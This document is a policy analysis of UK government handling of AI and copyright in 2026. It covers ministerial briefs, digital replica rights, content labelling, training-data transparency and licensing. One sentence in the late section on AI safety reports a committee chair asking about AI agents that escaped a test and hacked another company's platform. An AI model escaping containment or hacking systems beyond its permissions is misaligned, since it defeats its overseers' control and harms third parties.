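The House's *Our music industry needs stronger protections against the threat of AI* (2026) calls on Burnham first to firmly rule out a broad exception for commercial text and data mining, arguing that it would weaken copyright and stall the licensing market. It says the government should then prioritise licensing and require developers to disclose their training data, so that creators can find out whether their work was used. It also calls for protection against unauthorised digital replicas and for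 labels on AI-generated material.

She also suggested using public procurement. The government buys a lot of software, and it could favour AI suppliers that are open about their training data. This might influence a company that trains its models in Virginia, where UK copyright law does not apply, if the company wants British government contracts. It would not help creators much against a developer that sells only to consumers.

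Keeley did not mention DSIT's abolition or ask which minister was responsible. Her proposals came from the March report, and she would have had good reason to put them to any new prime minister. The reorganisation may have affected whom she addressed, since no minister for intellectual property had been confirmed when the article appeared. But Burnham is a well-known music fan, so music was also a natural subject to raise with him.

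Dame Caroline Dinenage sounded more impatient. She told the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects royalties for writers, that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" and accused the government of "sitting on its hands". ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026) appeared on 23 September, two months into Burnham's government, but her complaint was mainly about the delay under his predecessor. She was right that the law had not changed, but the government had stopped favouring the opt-out during those two years, which was a gain for creators.

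She found the first licensing deals encouraging but thought ministers had left the industry to solve the problem itself. She worried most about small rights holders and said collective licensing would be the best way to make sure they were paid. The society interviewing her would benefit from collective licensing, but the case for it does not depend on that. A novelist has little chance of negotiating with OpenAI alone, and the company has little reason to deal with thousands of writers individually.

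In the interview, Dinenage was more cautious about transparency than Keeley had been. She said the government should bring technology companies and rights holders together to discuss which measures should be in place, whereas Keeley wanted a mandatory framework. Dinenage did not complain about the division of responsibilities between departments, and said only that she looked forward to seeing how the government's thinking on licensing developed under a new prime minister. Three weeks later, in her House of Commons letter to Murray, she asked which minister was in charge.

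## What happened to the promised copyright work after July 2026?

The government missed at least one of the deadlines it set in March 2026. It had promised to open a consultation on digital replicas in the summer, but on 30 November the culture department still said the consultation would begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). An interim report on labelling AI-generated content was due in autumn, and the government does not appear to have confirmed whether it was published. The rest of the work had no deadlines. The government said it was working on all of it in its 27 August reply to Phelan's petition on training data.

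| Promise | Due | Latest known official position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Will begin before the end of 2026 (30 November) | Inquisitr |
| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | "Taking forward work" on labelling (27 August) | Phelan |
| Review of creators' control, including input transparency | None | Gathering views (27 August) | Phelan |
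| Working group for smaller creative organisations | None | Being set up (27 August) | Phelan |
| Monitoring of licensing markets | None | Under way (27 August) | Phelan |

The August dates do not show that the work stopped then, because officials can work for months without publishing anything. But Dame Caroline Dinenage's House of Commons letter of 13 October asked for news on replicas, labels, creators' control and licensing, which suggests that ministers had told Parliament little in the meantime.

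### The gap in the law on digital replicas

Suppose a stranger uses an audiobook recording to clone the narrator's voice, then sells a different book read in that voice. The stranger probably had to copy the recording to make the clone, but the publisher may well own the copyright in the recording, and copyright does not protect the voice itself. The 1988 Act gives performers some rights of their own, but only over performances they have given. Equity, the performers' union, has asked Parliament to extend those rights to computer-generated likenesses, according to *Actors Act Against AI*.

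Inquisitr quoted John Enser, a copyright specialist at the law firm CMS, as saying that performers in the UK have "no direct protections" against replicas. He thought that anyone who made a deepfake from an actor's voice had probably infringed somebody's rights, but that those rights might belong to a film studio rather than the actor. The narrator would likewise need the publisher to sue, and a publisher that hoped to sell cloned narration itself might not want to.

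Other laws help in some cases. Lewis Silkin's *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers as part of its campaign* (2023), a law firm's note, suggested that performers could use data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. That might get a voice recording deleted, but would not give the narrator a share of the sales. A passing-off claim is of little use unless the narrator is well known.

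Criminal law already forbids making or sharing fake intimate images of someone without their permission. Equity was therefore wrong to tell the culture secretary in its November letter that "there are no protections in place", although that claim is much closer to the truth for an advertisement in a cloned voice.

A workable new right would have to cover voices and faces that software has newly generated, because existing law deals with these worst. It would also need exceptions for impressionists who imitate politicians, for newspapers that may have to show a fake video in order to expose it, and for people who sound alike by chance. Because many people who make replicas are anonymous or abroad, victims would probably need a quick way to make platforms remove the replicas.

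Under Equity's plan, professional performers would have a property right in their likeness, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and to being falsely credited with something. The rights would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Mannerisms could be difficult to protect because a court would have to decide, for example, when a way of walking belonged to a particular comedian. Licensing for fixed periods would give performers some protection against permanently signing away their likeness, although Inquisitr's summary does not make clear whether they could also sell the right itself.

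Proposals in other countries offer models for protecting people from deepfakes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya described a Danish proposal under which people could demand the removal of a deepfake and claim compensation, with protection lasting up to 50 years after death. The US Copyright Office has recommended a federal law that would also protect everyone, not just celebrities.

In *Beyond Copyright*, an article for the Musicians' Union, Bosher considered how personality rights could give musicians more control over their voices and images.

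### The campaigns and the government's answers

Equity was campaigning on AI long before Burnham took office. Lewis Silkin reported that the union's 2023 toolkit gave performers sample contract clauses and a template letter for getting material taken down. Delegates at one of Equity's annual conferences voted to seek personality rights through the Trades Union Congress, according to Morning Star's *Creatives need a 'regime of personality rights' to protect them against AI*. In 2025 British actors voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scans on set.

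In late summer 2026 a separate campaign asked for a law against voice cloning. One of its founders, the audiobook narrator Alice Sockett, called the technology "an existential threat" to her industry, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Matt Lucas among stars calling for law to protect against AI*. The campaign also said that voice-cloning scams had targeted 28% of UK adults. That figure gives its case limited support, because fraud is already a crime and scammers who fake a relative's voice to ask for money are unlikely to worry about a licensing right.

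On 1 September, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would consult after sustained pressure from the entertainment industry. A government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers had announced a consultation on how to address the harms of replicas "while protecting legitimate innovation". The spokesperson's words closely followed Kendall's in March, although they sounded like a new commitment. The main difference was that Kendall had also said "in the summer".

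In her speech to the Labour Party conference on 30 September, culture secretary Lisa Nandy promised to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images" (Equity, 2026). Paul W Fleming, general secretary of the union Equity, welcomed the pledge and asked for personality rights as well. The parts of the speech that Equity quoted are about removing abusive content. Removing it would help a woman whose face somebody had put into a sexual video, but not a narrator whose cloned voice was being used to sell books.

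Equity then organised an open letter to Nandy. Megaphone UK, the campaign site that hosts it, recorded the first ten signatures on 19 November and the 5,000th on 25 November. *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) reported more than 6,000 by 30 November. Judi Dench, Olivia Colman, Emma Thompson and Stephen Fry also signed. The signatories accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft" for training on artists' work, but they demand only that personality rights be introduced "now".

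The culture department responded that it would look at ways to safeguard image rights, again "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that the consultation would begin before the end of the year. That timing comes from Inquisitr, which uses AI tools to produce its stories, and the department does not appear to have published it elsewhere. But it fits with everything else known about the consultation, and there is no official sign that the consultation had opened by early December.

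A consultation would also be only the first step. The one on AI and copyright opened in December 2024, and ministers reported on it fifteen months later. At that pace they would report on replicas in about March 2028, and Parliament would still have to pass a law. Replicas are a narrower subject and divide the two sides less, so the work could go faster.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels are meant to help people who cannot tell whether what they see is real. UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026), a motion tabled on 1 June and signed by 31 MPs, cited a KPMG study in which 72% of the UK public were unsure whether they could trust online content. It called mandatory labels "straightforward, proportionate, and technically feasible". MPs use such motions to put an opinion on record, and Parliament rarely debates them.

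UK law does not require anyone to label AI-generated content, although the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law for the Council of Europe, noted that many services already do so. A company can put a visible notice on a picture, record in the file how the picture was made, or hide a watermark in the pixels for software to detect. Anyone can crop out a notice, and information inside a file can disappear on upload, as with opt-outs. A watermark is harder to remove, but it is present only if the company that made the AI tool added it. A workable scheme would therefore need both toolmakers and platforms to cooperate.

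Even then, the people most likely to label their work are those who don't want to deceive anyone. If audiences got used to seeing labels, they might trust an unlabelled fake more than they do now. Labels would probably work better on advertising and stock pictures than against political disinformation.

*UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026), a commentary by the law firm RPC, describes British policy as moving towards the EU's approach. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output so that software can recognise it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. British companies that sell in Europe will have to comply with those rules anyway, which gives the taskforce a practical reason to recommend something similar.

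The taskforce did not yet exist on 8 June, almost twelve weeks after Kendall's announcement and six weeks before Burnham abolished DSIT. Narayan told Parliament on 22 May that the government "has committed to establishing" it, called it "forthcoming" on 5 June, and said on 8 June that the government "will" establish it and would publish the interim report in autumn.

The petition reply in August mentioned work on labelling but not a taskforce. In October Dinenage asked how far the government had got in setting one up and whether it still expected to publish the interim report on time. The government does not seem to have given an official answer. The report could still be on schedule, since officials may have been working on it privately and an autumn deadline could run until 21 December.

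### The petition on training data

Phelan's petition, which opened on 29 April, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data "in enough detail for creators to identify use of their work". Creators could then enforce their rights, negotiate licences and be paid.

The government agreed that more openness about training data could help rights holders assert their rights, and said its review would consider proposals "such as the statutory transparency duty proposed by the petition". In March it had proposed developing voluntary best practice before considering legislation. The August reply was slightly more encouraging for Phelan because it named a legal duty as a possibility, but ministers promised only to consider it.

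The government put off the main decisions. Its reply does not specify what developers should disclose, whether the law should require them to, or when the government will decide. Officials were still asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, the same questions that had divided respondents to the consultation.

In the petition, Phelan wanted enough detail to identify each work, while the government wanted any requirement to be useful but also "workable and proportionate". A short summary of sources might meet the government's conditions but not Phelan's. According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the Lords committee's March report, the committee had wanted more detail than the EU's summaries provide.

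A full list of works could also fail to show some creators whether their work was used. Developers collect much of their material from the web, so their records may consist of web addresses rather than titles or authors. A newspaper could search such a list for its own site, but this wouldn't work for an illustrator whose drawings other people had posted on hundreds of sites. Some respondents to the consultation had suggested answering requests about particular works, which might help the illustrator more.

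Somebody would have to check the answers, and in March the government had decided against giving any regulator that job. The duty would also have to cover models trained abroad but sold in the UK, or it would miss most of the large ones. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model may not know what went into the original, so the duty could reasonably require it to disclose only what it had added.

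### The review of creators' control

Kendall said that, besides transparency, the review would look at the standards and technical tools that creators use to control their works online, find the gaps and decide whether the government should fill them.

Controls still matter even though ministers have dropped their plan for an opt-out. Creators keep their rights without posting a notice, but a notice that crawlers can read makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance and can show a willing buyer where to get a licence. It may also have some effect abroad, where much of the copying happens.

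A useful control would have to overcome the known weaknesses of robots.txt. It should also separate AI training from ordinary web search, so that a newspaper can keep its articles out of a chatbot without disappearing from search results.

By 27 August the government was consulting creators, developers, lawyers, technical experts and standards bodies for the review. It had never set a publication date, so the review cannot be overdue. Dinenage asked for a date in October.

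### Small creators and the licensing market

The working group is for organisations too small to negotiate with AI companies on their own. In March Kendall said it would "explore whether there is a role for Government" in helping them to license their work. More than five months later, the government said in its reply to the petition that it was "establishing" the group. The reply did not include any members' names or meeting dates.

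The group's most obvious subject is collective licensing. Sharing out the money would be difficult, because the collecting society would need to know whose work each developer had used. Without that information, it would have to use a proxy such as sales or library loans, and might pay a bestselling author for training that had mostly used the work of obscure ones. Disclosure of training data would therefore help rightsholders paid through licences as well as those who want to sue.

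In May Baroness Keeley called the UK market for AI licences "emerging", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). She said the government now needed to create the right conditions for it. In its reply to the petition, the government did not update its March finding that the UK had almost no collective licences for training generative AI, and it gave no figures for any deal.

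The outline of one agreement from late 2026 is partly public. It covers performers' work and likenesses, not books or pictures. Equity negotiated it with Pact, the trade body for film and television producers, and Equity members were voting on it until 30 November. It has four parts on AI, including one on digital replicas, but Equity failed to get a guarantee that producers would delete replicas, according to a Deadline report cited by Inquisitr. An actor scanned for one film therefore has to trust the producer with the scan afterwards. A contract also binds only the people who sign it, so it cannot stop a stranger from making a replica from old episodes.

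The Creative Content Exchange was due to have a pilot platform by summer 2026. In March Kendall said that a pilot, funded by UK Research and Innovation and sponsored by the culture department, had begun with a first group of public institutions. The exchange would help museums and libraries more than living writers and artists, whose work these institutions often hold without owning the copyright.

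To monitor the market properly, officials would need to know how many developers were buying licences, what they paid, and how much of that money reached individual creators. The petition reply does not specify what the government is measuring or what result would persuade it to act.

Ministers and AI developers risk waiting for each other. The government wants to see how licensing develops before it changes the law, while developers may put off buying licences until they know whether the law will change. Ministers could end that wait without legislation by ruling out a copyright exception for commercial training.

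### Delays before and after July

Of the promised copyright work, the consultation on replicas is the most likely to have been delayed by the reorganisation. On 22 May Narayan was still promising it for the summer. The reorganisation then removed the minister who had announced it and left intellectual property without a confirmed minister for a month. However, no minister seems to have blamed the reorganisation for the missed date, and it is unclear how much of the consultation officials had written by July.

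The government had also hesitated over replicas well before then. In December 2025, Twycross (2025) said in *Arts*, a written answer for the culture department, that intervention "requires careful consideration given the complex legal landscape". In its March statement, the government promised to ask for views but did not commit to a new right.

Ministers had put off the larger questions about training for reasons unrelated to Burnham. In *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP*, dated 18 March, Nandy and Kendall (2026) told the culture committee that they would not reform copyright until they were confident that the changes would serve both the creative industries and AI. The May reply to the Lords committee mostly repeated the March position, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. The reply also confirmed that the government had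 "no current plans" to amend copyright law, in the words of a summary by the law firm Berry Smith, *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*.

The new government's reply to the petition set almost the same condition for changing the law as the March letter. Nandy, who signed that letter with Kendall, was still culture secretary. A change of departments may have slowed the working group and the review of creators' control, but neither had a timetable against which to measure a delay.

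## Does it matter that the AI minister does not hold intellectual property?

The split probably matters less than the reaction in July 2026 implied. Jonathan Reynolds, who heads BIST, is now the secretary of state responsible for both the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) and AI policy, as Liz Kendall was at DSIT. Below him, two ministers share work that Kanishka Narayan used to do alone. There are reasonable arguments for and against that arrangement, and the record since 2021 does not settle them.

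### The case for one minister

Looser rules on copying make AI training cheaper and reduce what creators can charge developers for using their work. In its reply to Phelan's petition, the government denied having to choose between the creative industries and the AI sector. But someone has to decide how much developers must disclose, or whether a research exception covers a commercial laboratory, and most answers will suit one side better than the other.

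A minister responsible for both AI and intellectual property can weigh the interests of developers and rights holders in one office. Suppose start-ups want an exception that would let them fine-tune models on medical journals, and the publishers want fees. A joint minister would hear from AI officials about the start-ups and from the IPO about the journals, then send the secretary of state a single recommendation. Because the briefs are separate, Chris McDonald and Narayan have to agree first or ask Reynolds to decide. A minister who meets developers every week should also be better at judging what they could practically disclose.

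If Narayan had kept the IPO when he was promoted, the minister for intellectual property would have attended Cabinet, which would have gone some way towards the stronger representation that World IP Review mentioned. Jo Johnson, who appears twice on CITMA's list of intellectual property ministers, attended Cabinet during his second spell in 2019, but he resigned after about six weeks, too soon for anyone to tell whether it helped. Reynolds can still raise intellectual property in Cabinet himself, but he has many other subjects to raise, including trade, steel and science.

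### The case for two

The main worry about a joint brief is a conflict of interest. Narayan's job is to get more AI built and used. In the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), he said that AI was now at the Cabinet table "so we can reindustrialise with AI". A minister with that aim has a reason to want cheap training data, and a novelist who asked him for stricter rules would be asking him to make his own job harder. If one minister handles AI and another handles intellectual property, someone more senior is more likely to hear both cases argued properly.

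McDonald is not neutral, however, because he is the minister for science, innovation and investment, and AI companies are among the investors a business department tries to attract. He also works for the same secretary of state as Narayan, so Reynolds faces the same conflict that Kendall did. Splitting the junior posts only makes it more likely that his officials will explain that conflict to him.

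Creators have a more independent advocate in Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. She and Reynolds, whose department oversees the IPO, are full members of the Cabinet, while Narayan only attends, so both formally outrank the AI minister there. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Narayan leads the AI Taskforce, whose chair answers to Andy Burnham, so he has a route to the prime minister that does not depend on formal rank.

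Universities had a similar argument about who would speak for them after DSIT closed. Times Higher Education's *Andy Burnham rings the changes in Whitehall* (2026) concluded that it mattered most whether ministers understood their subject, had a clear vision and could get the attention of Downing Street and the Treasury. By that standard, Narayan has better access than McDonald, and his ten months as minister for intellectual property also gave him an advantage on copyright. These advantages would be a reason to regret the split, even for someone who thought separate briefs were sounder in principle.

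### The record since 2021

Before DSIT existed, the science minister was usually responsible for intellectual property. From 2023 to July 2026, the minister responsible for it also covered AI. McDonald's appointment largely restored the older arrangement.

| Minister for intellectual property | Years | Main other subject | What happened on AI and copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Freeman | 2021–23, with a gap in 2022 | Science | Government proposed a broad exception, then dropped it |
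| Viscount Camrose | 2023–24 | AI | Talks on a voluntary code failed |
| Feryal Clark | 2024–25 | AI | Government proposed an exception with an opt-out |
| Kanishka Narayan | 2025–26 | AI | Government stopped preferring the opt-out |
| Chris McDonald | Since 2026 | Science | No new decision on training by early December |

The 2022 plan gave rights holders no way to opt out, so it was more generous to developers than the plan that followed. A publisher could still have charged for a subscription, but not extra for text and data mining.

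That summer John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP and former culture secretary, told the Commons that the creative industries were deeply concerned about the plan. He asked the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, to raise this urgently with the business department, which was then responsible for the IPO. Dorries instead defended the plan, saying it would promote AI and data mining "for the public good". Ministers have to support agreed policy in public, so she may have opposed it privately. But the government still proposed the exception creators feared most, even though they had a full Cabinet minister representing their sector and an intellectual property minister whose job was not AI.

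It dropped the plan in early 2023, when Freeman had the brief again. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and many more writers and artists had started to ask what AI companies were copying.

DSIT then gave both subjects to Camrose. The IPO brought rights holders and AI developers together to write a voluntary code of practice, and in February 2024 the government accepted that they could not agree on one. A joint minister could convene the two sides but could not force them to agree. Camrose might have had more success if he could have threatened legislation, which would have needed Cabinet support.

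Clark's post covered AI and copyright about as fully as a junior minister's could. The government's page for the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists AI regulation and AI opportunities alongside the IPO and the Copyright Tribunal. During her time, the government opened a consultation in which only 3% of respondents supported its preferred option, an opt-out. This could be cited as evidence that a minister responsible for both AI and intellectual property will favour developers, although the opt-out offered developers less than the plan made under a science minister two years earlier.

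Narayan covered both AI and copyright as a junior minister throughout, yet two secretaries of state still did much of the work that a joint brief might have saved them. Kendall told UK Parliament in December 2025 that she and Nandy had chaired a roundtable that September with creative businesses, AI developers and academics. They gave evidence together to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026, and on 18 March they wrote jointly to the culture committee about the government's reports. The two departments still had to agree at secretary of state level, and probably would have had to whoever held the junior posts.

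Five ministers are too few to show which arrangement works better, and much else changed at the same time. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 alone and a new governing party in 2024. Generative AI went from a specialist subject to something millions of people used, which made an exception far harder to propose quietly. Parliament used the 2025 data bill to pressure ministers, and well-known musicians joined the campaign. Any of these could explain why the government gave up the opt-out, regardless of what the minister was responsible for.

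The comparison counts against the stronger claims on each side, that McDonald's appointment will protect creators and that a joint minister would resolve the dispute. The government proposed a copyright exception in 2022, when the two briefs were separate, and the dispute continued through the three and a half years in which one minister held both. Creators defeated the exceptions proposed under each arrangement, but neither has yet led to compulsory disclosure of training data.

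Progress has also been slow on copyright questions unrelated to AI. In 2024 the culture committee recommended the Smart Fund, a levy that would have makers of electronic devices pay creators and performers a small part of each device's value to cover private copying. More than 50 countries have similar schemes, according to ALCS, whose writers would benefit from one. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee, told ALCS that the government had not ruled the fund out but wanted more research on how people copy things now. There is little sign that the AI brief delayed the fund, though a minister with no AI duties might have had more time for it.

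### What reorganising departments costs

Closing DSIT may have affected copyright work more than the division of briefs did. In 2010, Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy studied new departments for the Institute for Government, using case studies and interviews with people involved. They estimated that setting up a department cost about £15 million in the first year, and far more if staff from different departments had to move to the same pay scale. They also found that productivity could take up to two years to recover.

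The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, surveyed the organisations involved instead. It counted more than 90 reorganisations of departments and their public bodies between May 2005 and June 2009, and put the gross cost of the 51 in its survey at £780 million, or about £15 million each. The two averages are similar but measure different things, since many of the changes in the survey involved smaller public bodies. Both are also more than sixteen years old, and neither study can measure the effect of the sort of delay creators would notice, such as a consultation opening six months late.

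Almost all of this cost comes from moving officials, computers and payrolls. Burnham could have given intellectual property to a second DSIT minister without paying it, and he would still have had to pay it if Narayan had taken the IPO with him to BIST. The evidence on reorganisations is therefore relevant to abolishing DSIT, but has little bearing on who should have held intellectual property afterwards. The IPO has its own offices, fee income and chief executive, so it could change parent departments with less upheaval than a policy team that had to be split in two.

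First reactions to a reorganisation are a poor guide to how much damage it does. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, did not want universities to become "a small cog" in a large business department, but Times Higher Education reported that within days of the announcement he was "enthusiastic about the future". The magazine attributed this partly to universities falling in line with their new funders. It still criticised the creation of DSIT and its abolition three years later as a waste of valuable time.

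### Copyright in the government's AI plans

If the split harmed creators, it would most likely be because ministers planned the country's AI strategy without considering copyright. Dinenage raised this risk in October, while the strategy was still being developed, according to her House of Commons letter.

The AI Taskforce's launch announcement gave her some grounds for concern. The Cabinet Office said the Taskforce would direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, transform public services and spread growth across the country, but did not mention copyright, intellectual property or the creative industries. Ministers compared the unit to the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which had to obtain vaccines quickly and which nearly everyone wanted to succeed. An AI strategy creates losers as well as winners, so a unit modelled on the vaccine effort may need to try harder to hear from people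 who object.

*Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI*, in the trade magazine PCR, reports that the Cabinet Office intended to build AI into every department's work instead of treating it as a separate policy area. That is more encouraging, because copyright would then belong in the strategy even though the AI minister does not oversee it. But nothing the government published about the Taskforce at its launch committed it to that.

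By September, most of the political argument about AI was about safety. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. UnHerd (2026) reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit AI systems far more capable than people. The chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked another company's platform, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, but she did not ask about copyright.

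Narayan set out the government's approach to AI regulation that month in an article for *The Times*, and sent a copy to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee. In his covering letter, Narayan said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before.

Narayan cited copyright at the Labour Party conference as a reason not to legislate on superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, quoted him as telling an audience that "it is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain, given the copyright position. He argued that Britain also lacked the energy and data centres, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

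John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copying under a licence is lawful, as Narayan had told Parliament in October 2025. A developer that trains without a licence risks being sued by copyright owners but is unlikely to be prosecuted. Buyers took Narayan to mean that licensing enough material for a frontier model would be very difficult and expensive.

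Copyright would be a strange way to regulate AI safety. It restricts copying in the UK regardless of how dangerous the resulting model is, so it would stop a harmless model trained on pirated novels but allow a dangerous one trained on licensed text. Since the Getty ruling, it also does little to keep out models trained abroad. The shortage of data centres may not last either. DSIT had expected capacity to rise from 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 to between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030.

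Narayan also told the conference audience that he wanted Britain to have "a minimal level of sovereign capability" in AI. If he wants companies to build frontier models in Britain, he will eventually want them to be able to train here, through licences or an exception, but if he is relying on copyright to prevent superintelligence, he should want to leave the law as it is. A minister with both briefs would have had to choose, whereas Narayan can make both arguments because McDonald's officials have to work out what the law should be. This is the clearest practical problem with the split so far, though the evidence for it is limited to one remark at a conference.

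On 30 November Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. He proposed four international guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, listed them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public confidence that AI does good. It did not mention copyright or creators. Burnham also sent the committee a two-page letter, published that evening as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

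He had urgent reasons to concentrate on security. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered an attack that he thought AI tools had made possible. In a transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister said victims had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Copyright would probably have come second to security whoever was responsible for it.

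Creators might still benefit from the safety agenda. Burnham's call for openness concerned risks and incidents, so it would not oblige a developer to list the novels it had trained on. But he also suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. If the government persuaded companies to admit them, the companies would find it harder to argue that no outsider can look at their training data. Someone would have to put this argument to Burnham, and the experts' instructions would have to cover training data.

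Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Reynolds and Nandy could use it to settle a disagreement about AI training, in place of the digital and technology committee that Burnham abolished in July. The announcement did not name the new committee's members, and described its purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities while managing it safely. If Nandy is a member and copyright is on the agenda, she will be able to argue the creators' case directly to the prime minister, with Reynolds present to answer for copyright law.
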